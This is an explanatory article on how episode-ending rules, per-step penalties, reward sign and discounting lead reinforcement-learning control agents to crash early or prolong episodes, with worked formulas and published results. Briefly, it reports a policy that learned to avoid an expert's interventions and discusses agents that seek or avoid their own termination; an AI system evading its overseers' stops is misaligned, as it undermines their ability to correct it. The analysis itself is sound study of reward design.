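# Episode endings and per-step penalties that teach control agents to crash early

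## How episodes end and how an agent values what comes next

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions bring more reward. Engineers use this method to train controllers for racing cars, drones and legged robots, often in a simulator first because most early attempts end in a crash or a fall.

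One common reward design can train such a controller to crash as soon as it can. A designer who wants a fast car deducts a little reward at every step, so that a slow lap loses more reward than a quick one. Hitting a wall ends the run and stops the deductions. If the finish is far away, driving straight into the nearest wall may lose the least reward, and an algorithm that searches for the highest total will tend to settle on doing that.

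### Episodes, rewards and returns

For a simulated car on a track, an episode is one run, from one reset to the next. The simulator advances in short, equal steps. At each step the agent reads the car's state (its position, speed and distance from the walls) and sets the steering and throttle. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that turns states into actions. The episode ends when the car crosses the finish line, hits a wall or runs out of time. Working set-ups are similar. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), which uses small-scale racing cars, hitting a wall or a competitor brings a reward of −25 and ends the episode.

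The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Later rewards usually count for less. If r1 is the next reward, r2 the one after it, and so on, then

G = r1 + γ r2 + γ² r3 + …

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the car is three steps from the finish, each step on the track brings −1, and the step across the line brings 20. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 20 = 14.3. Without discounting (γ = 1) it would be 18.

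One step later, only two rewards remain, −1 and 20, so the return from there is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. The earlier return equals −1 plus 0.9 times this one, or −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3. The return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. Most algorithms that train control agents are based on this relation.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run could go on forever. A car that collected −1 at every step forever would have a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 for γ = 0.9 and −100 for γ = 0.99. The choice of γ also sets how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and control agents take many steps in little time. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car that takes 20 control steps a second, so a reward five seconds away lies 100 steps ahead. That reward would keep about 37 percent of its weight at γ = 0.99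 and almost none at γ = 0.9.

### Value functions and bootstrapping

The same policy can produce different returns from the same state, because the car may slide a little more on one run than on another. The value of a state, written V(s), is the average return expected from that state under a given policy. Suppose that from some point on the track the car finishes four times in five, for a return of 14.3, and otherwise hits the wall on the next step, for a return of −1. The value of that point is 0.8 × 14.3 + 0.2 × (−1), or about 11.2. The value function gives the value of every state. In practice nobody knows it exactly, so the algorithm trains an estimate called the critic, which is usually a neural network. Many algorithms estimate a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a), which lets them compare actions directly.

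An algorithm could train the critic by waiting for each episode to end and adding up what the car received. Most use a shortcut. After a single step, which pays r and leads to a new state s′, they form the target

r + γ V(s′)

and move the old estimate some way toward it. Using an estimated value in place of rewards that nobody has yet observed is called bootstrapping. Say the critic puts the car's present state at 10. The car takes a step, receives −1 and arrives in a state that the critic puts at 17. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3, and an algorithm that moves a tenth of the way revises its estimate from 10 to 10.43. Over many such updates the finish reward works its way back along the track, from the last few metres to the starting grid.

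The shortcut also passes on errors. If the critic had wrongly estimated the next state's value as 7, the target would have been 5.3, so an error of 10 in that estimate would have caused an error of 9 in the target for the state before it.

### Termination and truncation

When the car stops for good, there is no next state to estimate, so the algorithm needs a rule for the last step. The right rule depends on why the episode ended. A termination is part of the task, such as a crash, a fall or a finish, and no reward follows it. A truncation is imposed from outside, usually by a time limit, when the task could have continued. For a task with no time limit of its own, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target as r at a termination and r + γ V(s′) at every other step, including timeouts. For the car, with γ = 0.9 and no extra penalty for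 a crash, the targets are as follows.

| What happens on this step | Reward | Value of what follows | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives on | −1 | 17 | 14.3 |
| The car crosses the finish line | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The car hits a wall | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The time limit stops the car mid-track | −1 | 17 | 14.3 |

The timeout has the same target as an ordinary step because the training program's time limit ended the run while the car was still on its way to the finish.

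The task, rather than the physics of the event, determines whether an ending is a termination or a truncation. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Gymnasium library of training environments, lists task success, task failure and a robot's fall as terminations, but it counts a robot going out of bounds as a truncation, like a time limit. A time limit can also be part of the task. If the car's score is the distance it covers in sixty seconds, reaching the sixtieth second is a termination, and the agent's observations need to include the time remaining.

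For a long time, Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned a single flag, "done", when an episode ended for any reason. Version 0.26 replaced it with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", because many users had treated every "done" as a termination and so gave interrupted episodes a remaining value of zero, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

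### What a value of zero does to the agent

The zero in the table is a convention. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) describe its usual form in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. After an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, an imaginary state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step. This lets the same formula for the return cover tasks that end and tasks that do not. The simulator puts the car back on the grid for a new episode, but rewards from that episode do not count toward the return of the old one.

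An agent receives no further reward once an episode ends, so the value of what comes next is zero. Ending the episode is therefore a loss if the rest would have brought a positive return, and a gain if it would have brought a negative one. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this effect. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or it can step into a terminal state and stop. The task has two versions with identical states and moves, and the best policy is to keep alternating when every reward is +1 but to leave at once when every reward is −1.

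For the same reason, a time penalty, a constant negative reward at each step, is riskier than it looks. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward shifts all values by the same amount, so it doesn't change which actions are best. Honda and colleagues can therefore safely subtract an estimate of the average reward at every step to steady the critic, because their set-up has no terminal state. In a task with terminal states, the constant applies only until the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step lowers the return by 10 for a car that drives forever, but by only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for a car that hits a wall on its third step.

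Both effects appear in trained agents. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) plays Crafter, a survival game with a fixed list of achievements. The critic's prediction drops after each achievement until it stays near zero, and in many cases the agent then ends the episode by walking into lava. The paper's explanation is that each loss of health brings a small negative reward, and the later recovery brings an equal positive reward that is discounted, so an agent with no achievements left can expect a slightly negative return from staying alive. Death by lava brings no such penalty, whereas starvation or combat drains health first. This is an interpretation of observed behaviour, but the arithmetic supports it, since a loss now and an equal gain later have a negative discounted sum whenever γ is below 1.

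Racing cars rewarded for speed have the opposite incentive, to avoid crashing. Honda and colleagues reward their car for its speed and penalize collisions in proportion to the speed just before impact. The car can reverse away from a wall and resume driving within seconds, but the conventional update treats the collision as a termination and leaves out all the reward the car would have earned afterward. The researchers call this lost reward a "hidden collision penalty" because it makes collisions look worse than the written reward does.

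An ending can dominate training even when the designer attaches no reward to it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a policy during fine-tuning. The researchers marked each stop as a termination and kept the added reward at zero throughout. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, but its success rate on the task collapsed. The researchers then treated stops as truncations instead.

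### Why the car learns to crash

With the same rewards as before and no crash penalty (a one-off negative reward for ending in failure), the car gets a higher return by crashing when it is thirty steps from the finish line and three steps from a wall. Driving to the line means 29 steps at −1 and then a reward of 20, for a discounted return of −8.59, while driving into the wall gives −2.71. Crashing is also better without discounting (γ = 1), where the returns are −9 and −3. An algorithm that works properly will therefore arrive at an early-crash policy, one that ends the episode by failure because failure yields the higher return. Three steps from the line, finishing is worth 14.3, so the same reward function favours a clean finish from one part of the track and a crash from another. The point where the preference switches can be calculated from the per-step penalty, the finish reward, the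 crash penalty and γ with simple algebra.

An agent that crashes early to avoid per-step penalties is correctly optimising a wrongly specified objective. The designer wanted a fast finish but wrote a rule that makes crashing the fastest way to end the penalties. A better algorithm or longer training will only make the agent crash more reliably. Fixing the problem requires changing the rewards or the rules about what ends an episode.

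Letting the car drive on after a crash can slow training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) notes that ending episodes on failure typically speeds up training greatly, and standard benchmarks for simulated walking end the episode whenever the body loses its balance. The paper also plots how the total cost varies with the control settings for an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must hold upright. When costs are combined with early termination, the plot gains a local optimum at which the run ends as early as possible. The paper suggests adding a penalty at termination or an "alive bonus", a constant positive reward for every step that does not end the episode, and warns that badly balanced positive and negative reward terms can do harm.

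A car can also learn to crash when the reward function is sound but the critic is wrong. Suppose that, from some corner, the true value of finishing is 5 and the true value of crashing is −1. A critic trained on few successful finishes may estimate the value of finishing at −4, and the policy will then steer toward the wall even though finishing is better under the objective. Code that treats timeouts as crashes also causes errors, because it replaces the value of the rest of the run with zero. Raising the crash penalty may hide such errors, but it doesn't correct the critic. Even a perfect critic won't help if the rewards make crashing worth more than finishing.

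## Calculating when an early crash pays more than continuing

According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter of translations from Chinese, researchers trained simulated wolves to catch sheep. A wolf received +10 for a catch, −1 for running into a rock, which killed it, and −0.1 for each second without a catch. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves had become worse at catching sheep and ran into the rock instead.

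Hitting the rock carries the same penalty as ten seconds of hunting without a catch. Suppose a hunt always stops after T seconds and ends in a catch with probability p. Its average return is 10p − 0.1T, which is better than the −1 for crashing when p is greater than 0.01T − 0.1. A hunt of less than ten seconds is better than crashing even with no chance of a catch. A twenty-second hunt needs a chance of more than 10 percent, and a one-minute hunt needs more than 50 percent. A hunt of 110 seconds or longer cannot do better than crashing, even if the catch is certain.

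If the game has no time limit and a rock is always close by, it is easier to consider one second at a time. Each extra second of hunting carries a penalty of 0.1, and the wolf can still hit the rock afterward. With probability h, the wolf makes a catch in that second and gets +10 instead of −1, a gain of 11. Hunting is better when 11h is greater than 0.1, which means the wolf's chance of a catch must be above about 0.9 percent per second, or one catch every 110 seconds on average.

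The wolves did learn to catch sheep once the researchers trained them for longer. One of the game's designers, known as Sdust, said the main problem had been too few iterations. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because a wolf that has barely learned to steer may well have less than a 0.9 percent chance per second of catching a sheep, while a competent one should have a far higher chance. Crashing into the rock was the better choice only for wolves below that threshold. With other numbers, crashing can be the better choice even for an agent that steers perfectly.

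### The break-even formulas

Take a racing car that pays a penalty c at each of the next N steps and then crosses the finish line. The step that ends the episode pays a finish bonus B, or costs a crash penalty C, in place of the usual −c. Without discounting, finishing returns B − cN and crashing at once returns −C. An immediate crash is better when

C < cN − B

The right-hand side is the net loss from finishing. If the bonus is larger than the total penalties on the way to it, the right-hand side is negative, and crashing earns less reward than finishing even with a crash penalty of zero.

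A car that needs m penalized steps to reach a wall receives those penalties before it crashes, so the condition becomes C < c(N − m) − B. For the earlier car, which is three steps from a wall (c = 1, B = 20, C = 1 and m = 2), finishing and crashing give the same total reward when the line is 24 steps away.

Discounting changes the calculation a good deal. Let K = c/(1 − γ), the loss from paying c at every step forever. No stream of per-step penalties, however long, can cost more than K. A car that finishes after N steps avoids the rest of the stream, which is worth γ^N × K from where it stands now, and collects the bonus at the same discount. The returns are

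finishing: −K + γ^N × (K + B)

crashing at once: −C

so an immediate crash is better when

C < K − γ^N × (K + B)

A crash penalty of K or more therefore makes finishing better than an immediate crash at any distance, as long as the finish bonus isn't negative. If C is smaller than K, crashing gives a higher return beyond some distance, because γ^N shrinks toward zero as N grows. A bigger bonus increases that distance but cannot remove it. For the earlier car with γ = 0.9, the same algebra shows that crashing becomes better between 14 and 15 steps from the line, much closer than the 24 steps without discounting.

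In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) derive the same threshold for deterministic tasks in which every step gives the same reward r. The discounted objective favours the shortest episode when the value of ending is above r/(1 − γ), which is −K for the car, and the longest when it is below. They suggest treating the value of ending as a setting to tune, and raising it when rewards are negative so that the agent finishes sooner. This is sensible when every ending is a success. But a car can also end its episode by hitting a wall, and raising the value of all endings would make crashing more attractive too, so the finish and the crash need separate values.

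### A one-minute lap

Suppose the per-step penalty is c = 0.1, a lap takes N = 1200 steps (one minute at twenty control steps a second), the finishing bonus is B = 200 and the crash penalty is C = 5. Without discounting, the step penalties total 120, so finishing is worth +80 and crashing −5. But most training algorithms discount future rewards, and the result depends heavily on the discount factor γ.

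| γ | Bonus, seen from the start | Penalties | Return from finishing | Return from crashing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −120 | +80 | −5 |
| 0.9999 | 177.4 | −113.1 | +64.3 | −5 |
| 0.999 | 60.2 | −69.9 | −9.7 | −5 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −5 |

At γ = 0.99, a common choice, discounting leaves the bonus worth almost nothing at the starting grid, while the penalties begin at once and keep most of their weight for the first few seconds. Crashing therefore gives a return 5 higher than continuing. Raising γ to 0.999 isn't enough to reverse this, because it also makes the later penalties count for more. Continuing becomes better at about γ = 0.9991.

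At γ = 0.99, the car gets a higher return by finishing if it is within 371 penalized steps (about 19 seconds) of the finish line, and by crashing if it is further back. An agent trained only from starting positions near the end of the lap could therefore appear to work well, then drive into a wall when it starts from the grid.

Increasing the bonus is impractical here, because B would have to be about 864,000 to make finishing worthwhile from the grid at γ = 0.99. Raising the crash penalty to 10 makes crashing worse than finishing, but a car that stands still forever also loses 10, and finishing is better than standing still by only 0.0012. The errors of a neural-network critic could easily exceed such a small difference, so the car may settle on an idle policy, which avoids failure by not moving.

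In some tasks, the discounted return and the total reward favor different behavior however close γ is to 1. Yin and colleagues construct an example with two states. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1, moving back gives γ, and leaving from the second state gives −1. Starting from the first state, an agent that goes to the second and leaves receives −2 in total, while one that moves back and forth forever loses 1 − γ on every round trip, so its total loss grows without limit. Yet the discounted return is higher for moving back and forth forever (−1) than for leaving (−1 − γ). The example is contrived, since one of the rewards is γ itself, but it is a reason to calculate both returns instead of assuming that a γ near 1 will make them agree.

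### When crashing pays only for a beginner

The formulas so far assume that a car that tries to finish will finish. Early in training it usually won't. In the one-minute lap without discounting, finishing is worth +80. If a failed attempt ends in a wall halfway round, it scores −65, made up of 60 in step penalties and 5 for the crash. A car that finishes with probability p therefore averages 80p − 65(1 − p) by trying, which is better than the −5 of an immediate crash only if p is above 41 percent.

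So a beginner that finishes one lap in ten gets a higher return by crashing at the start, even though the best policy finishes every time. The wolves were in the same situation. Once an agent has learned to crash immediately, it no longer sees the rest of the track, so it gains no experience that would help it improve. Longer training may fix this, as it did with the wolves, but only if the agent keeps trying other actions often enough to get better at driving.

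Starting some episodes near the finish makes trying to finish worthwhile at a much lower success rate. With 100 penalized steps to go, finishing gives a return of 190 and crashing halfway gives −10, so trying has a higher expected return than crashing immediately once the car succeeds more than 2.5 percent of the time. What the car learns there can then help it from starting points further back.

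None of this helps when crashing is optimal. At γ = 0.99, even a driver that never fails gets −10 for completing the lap, compared with −5 for crashing. A designer can check for this before training by putting the best plausible lap time into the discounted formula. If finishing still gives a lower return than crashing, the designer has to change the rewards, the rules for ending an episode or the discount factor. If finishing gives a much higher return and the agent still crashes on purpose, the problem is more likely to lie in exploration, skill or the critic's estimates.

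### Why adding a constant to every reward is not neutral

In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward does not change which policy is best, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, b/(1 − γ).

Now let the agent end the episode. If T steps receive the constant before the step that ends the episode, the return rises by

b + γb + … + γ^(T−1) × b = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T × b/(1 − γ)

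The first term on the right is the same whatever the agent does. The second equals the amount a one-off penalty of b/(1 − γ) on the final step would subtract from the return. Adding b to every step's reward is therefore equivalent to adding a constant to the return and penalizing the agent by b/(1 − γ) for ending the episode.

For a time penalty, b is negative, so the charge becomes a reward. In the one-minute lap at γ = 0.99, replacing a penalty of 0.1 per step with a bonus of 10 for any ending would leave the agent's choices unchanged. The finish bonus of 200 is then effectively 210, and the −5 meant to punish a crash is effectively +5, which makes the fault obvious without further calculation. An alive bonus of 0.1 per step is instead equivalent to a penalty of 10 for any ending, including a successful one, so its size needs care.

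The same result follows from a theorem on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a discounted task that goes on forever. Adding a constant b per step is a special case, with the potential −b/(1 − γ) in every state. When episodes end, the guarantee needs a further condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard one, a potential of zero at every terminal state. As *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, a nonzero potential there adds a term γ^n × Φ(s_n) to the return of an episode that ends in state s_n after n steps, and this term can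 change which policy is best. A nonzero constant b gives every terminal state a nonzero potential, so the guarantee does not cover it when episodes end.

To meet the condition, the car would have to receive a penalty of c/(1 − γ) whenever an episode ends, whether at the finish or at the wall. That would completely cancel the effect of the time penalty, including the incentive to drive fast. Applying the penalty only to crashes keeps that incentive and removes the incentive to crash, which is the reason for the earlier rule that C should be at least c/(1 − γ).

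Constants can also enter a reward function without anyone choosing them. Some designers train a reward function on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual method, which assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher sum of rewards. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally, so the choices contain no information about the constant. The constant matters when the agent can end its episodes, and Knox and colleagues found that the method performed catastrophically in grid worlds with such endings unless they corrected for the missing constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to include the absorbing state's zero-reward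 steps in training to fix the zero point for all other rewards.

Even in a task that never ends, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, the constant can affect learning. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100, and the critic has to learn this offset along with the small differences between actions. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that standard discounted methods perform much worse on continuing tasks after such a shift, while methods that subtract the average reward are unaffected.

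### A theorem about ideal agents

The effect of a reward shift does not depend on the training algorithm. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of it for AIμ, an agent closely related to AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. AIμ chooses actions in the same way but knows its true environment from the start.

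The probabilities that these agents assign to their next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. This reward is implicit in the mathematics, so it remains zero when a designer shifts all the other rewards.

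Under the theorem, if all rewards are negative and bounded, and some available action leads to certain and immediate death, AIμ will take such an action. This is because a fatal action has a value of 0 and every other action has a negative value. Under a companion theorem for rewards of zero or more, AIμ avoids certain death as long as some other action has a value above 0. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus turns an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks death, provided the rewards are strictly below 0. An action that brought a reward of exactly 0 forever would tie with death.

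In the racing example, the theorem covers a car with no finish bonus and no crash penalty. A bonus breaks the assumption that all rewards are negative, and a penalty breaks the assumption that dying brings no negative reward, so a designer who uses either still has to calculate the break-even point. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which actions are fatal. AIXI has to learn this, but it only observes histories in which it has survived. Each risk it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe, so its estimate of the probability of death on the path it follows tends to zero. It can still assign a high probability to death from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. A simulated car doesn't have this problem, because the simulator resets it after every crash and the training algorithm learns from the data.

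Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might act as a "tripwire" that leads a dangerously capable agent to shut itself down. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would itself be a safety risk.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the interpretation of missing probability as death, which they call the mainstream view, and cite the result on negative rewards. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It could equally represent ignorance about what happens next, which an agent could handle cautiously by assuming the worst possible future. The two interpretations give the same values if 0 is the lowest possible reward, because the worst future is then zero reward forever, but they give different values if rewards can be negative.

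In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50 percent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and death is worth 0, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the risky policy becomes the better one. An agent that assumes the worst future instead fills in the steps after death with the lowest reward on the scale. For that agent, the risky policy is worth 4/3 before the shift and −5/3 after it. Both values are higher than the safe policy's, so the shift doesn't change the agent's choice.

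## Testing whether the sign of the reward changes how long episodes last

If the arithmetic is right, a negative reward at every step should encourage an agent to end its episodes and a positive one should discourage it from doing so, even when the rewards carry no useful information about the task. Researchers can test this by keeping the task fixed and changing only the sign of the reward, or only the value assigned after an episode ends. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021. Results from 2025 and 2026 on simulated traffic, drones and robot arms are mostly consistent with them.

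### A pendulum with one adjustable number

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* includes an inverted pendulum whose controller has only one setting, θ, so its cost can be plotted completely. At each step, the controller applies a torque equal to θ times the pendulum's angle from upright. This torque pushes the pendulum back up if θ is negative and further over if θ is positive. The cost of each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. For each value of θ, the researchers averaged the total cost over ten episodes with different starting angles.

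When nothing ends the episode early, the cost is lowest at about θ = −0.1. This is roughly the weakest setting that holds the pendulum up, because at small angles gravity in the simulation pulls it over with a strength of about 0.098 times the angle. The plot also has a false optimum near θ = 0, where the controller uses less torque by letting the pendulum hang down.

The researchers then ended each episode once the angle exceeded 2.0 radians, or about 115 degrees. This prevents the pendulum from hanging down, but it creates the trap described earlier, at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum past the limit. A stronger push would end the episode sooner but use more torque. The simulation's equations give a total penalty for a fall that is roughly proportional to (1 + θ²)/√(θ + 0.098). This is lowest at θ ≈ 0.52, close to the optimum in the plot.

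Balancing the pendulum is still the best solution, but an algorithm that improves θ in small steps can get stuck at 0.5 if it starts on that side.

Adding an alive bonus or a termination penalty removes the incentive to crash early. So does replacing the costs with rewards that are always positive. The researchers used e^(−angle²) + e^(−torque²) at each step. The alive bonus is the cleaner comparison because it only adds a constant, whereas the exponentials also change how strongly large errors count. In a separate pendulum test, where the algorithm chose a whole sequence of torques in advance, it converged more slowly with the exponential rewards than with the costs.

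### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded behaviour, so nobody has to write a reward function. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a common version. It uses a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with D, but researchers calculate it with several different formulas, and the choice of formula determines the reward's sign.

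| Discriminator's estimate D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unlike the expert) | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 (like the expert) | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Both D and 1 − D lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are negative. All three formulas rank actions in the same order, but however well or poorly the agent imitates, −log(1 − D) gives it a positive reward at every step and log D gives it a negative one.

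Kostrikov and colleagues showed in 2018 that these rewards bias agents when the value after an episode ends is set to zero, as is usual. The reward −log(1 − D) creates a survival bias, an incentive to prolong the episode even when the expert would finish, while log D creates a termination bias, an incentive to end it even when the expert would continue.

In one of their examples, the expert moves from state A to state B and then to the goal. Another agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives the backward move a D of zero, but it still rewards the repeated move from A to B. With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44 and the expert's route has a return of only 1.78, even though the discriminator cannot be trained any better.

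Kostrikov and colleagues also measured the effect of a positive sign alone. They fixed D at 0.5 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, so that every step gave the same reward of 0.69 and the agent learned nothing from demonstrations. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. But with the positive reward −log(1 − D), a robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

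The remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of fixing it at zero. The discriminator receives an extra input that marks this state, so it can compare how often the expert and the agent reach it. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's don't, the agent is rewarded for ending an episode. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its task.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of the remedy, with more than 500,000 agents trained on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour. On those five, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other formulas when endings had a value of zero, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers switched on the learned absorbing-state reward. The experiment compared task scores rather than episode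 lengths, but the result is hard to explain unless much of the advantage came from the incentive to survive.

### When an episode can end in success or failure

A single learned reward for the absorbing state works if all endings are alike. But a racing car's episode can end at the finish line or at a wall, and Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) argued in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that this approach fails in such tasks. If the expert always succeeds, the absorbing state earns a high reward, and an agent that fails enters the same state and gets the same reward. That reward can outweigh all the rewards from earlier in the episode. At γ = 0.99, receiving it at every step forever after the episode ends adds up to 99 times its value, while the expert's episodes in their experiments lasted only about ten steps.

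Jena and colleagues tested this on five small grid worlds. Two end only when the agent reaches a goal. The other three can also end in failure, when the agent opens any of four doors other than the red one (GoToDoor), opens a blue door before a red one (RedBlueDoors), or steps into lava (DistShift). They call log D − log(1 − D) a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

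| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant negative, log 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The results are clear evidence of survival bias. With the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every grid world, and the agents almost never succeeded. With the constant negative reward, agents solved the empty room, where the only way to end the episode is to succeed, but never solved RedBlueDoors, where they could end the episode sooner by opening the blue door right away. In GoToDoor, agents trained with the learned absorbing-state reward succeeded 26 percent of the time, about what they would achieve by opening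 one of the four doors at random.

The evidence against log D is weaker. In GoToDoor, its episodes were shorter and its success rate was lower than with the neutral reward, which fits a termination bias. But the success rates were 93 and 97 percent, each measured over 60 test episodes (20 for each of three training runs), so the gap is only two or three episodes. Negative rewards also did better than the learned absorbing-state reward in all three worlds with several endings, though this may be partly because Jena and colleagues used their own version of that method with a different training algorithm.

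A simple example also supports the neutral reward. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives a reward of 1 for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, an agent can finish and receive 1, or it can alternate forever between wrong and right moves. Alternating is better whenever γ is above 0.618, and it returns about 50 at γ = 0.99. If wrong moves receive −1 instead of 0, each loop has a negative discounted return, so finishing is best.

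Real discriminators are not ideal, and at the start of training they easily distinguish a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is close to 0 and the neutral reward is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that agents trained with this formula often end their episodes early for that reason.

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found results that fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 is the expert's score, agents trained with −log(1 − D) scored between 1.0 and 1.1 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots with four, one and two legs. Agents trained with log D or the neutral reward scored within 0.02 of zero. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, agents scored above 0.88 with all three formulas. These two tasks are a useful control because their episodes have a fixed length, so the agent cannot escape negative rewards by ending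 them early.

Wang concluded that termination bias is more common than survival bias. This may be due more to the choice of benchmarks than to rewards in general, since none of Wang's tasks resembled the grid worlds where the agent had to finish quickly. Making the reward positive was not always enough. A reward of e^D, which is never below 1, failed on Ant and reached only 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang guesses that it rewards poor imitation too much early in training.

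### A pair of tasks for detecting the bias

An algorithm with a survival bias will look good on a walking task, and one with a termination bias will look good on a task that rewards a quick finish. The two small tasks from *DERAIL* described earlier distinguish these biases from real learning. An algorithm has to prolong the episode to its ten-step limit in EarlyTerm+, where every reward is +1, and end it early in EarlyTerm−, where every reward is −1.

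The researchers ran three implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs on each task and demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three nominally implement the same algorithm, so a difference in the code was enough to reverse the agent's behaviour.

A method that learns rewards from preferences between clips produced results ranging from random to expert level. Because the clips were equally long, comparing them gave no information about a constant reward. The agent therefore kept its initial reward function, whose sign was random.

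The tasks are public and quick to run, so anyone who trains an agent on learned rewards can use them as a first check. Success on EarlyTerm+ but failure on EarlyTerm− suggests a survival bias, and the opposite result suggests a termination bias. An algorithm needs to pass both tasks, but they cannot detect the confusion between success and failure that Jena and colleagues described, because they have only one terminal state.

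The documentation for imitation, a software library for these methods, recommends the stricter rule of comparing algorithms only on tasks with fixed-length episodes. According to the documentation, learning a reward for the absorbing state removes the bias, but episode endings still give away information. If episodes stop whenever a robot falls, the algorithm can learn from the endings alone that falling matters.

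### Evidence from cars, drones and robot arms

Recent projects still have to correct the sign of their rewards, and the right sign depends on the task. For robot-arm tasks that end on success, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes subtracting the highest possible reward to make the reward at every step negative, because agents with positive rewards never finish. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains walking robots, instead adds a constant survival reward to discourage early endings.

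The size of the constant also matters. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, trained simulated road users with the neutral reward. Their discriminator usually classified the simulated driving correctly, so the average reward was negative, and agents often learned to end their episodes quickly by colliding or leaving the road. An earlier fix had added 5 to every reward. The researchers replaced it with an offset that changes during training to keep the average reward at a chosen positive level.

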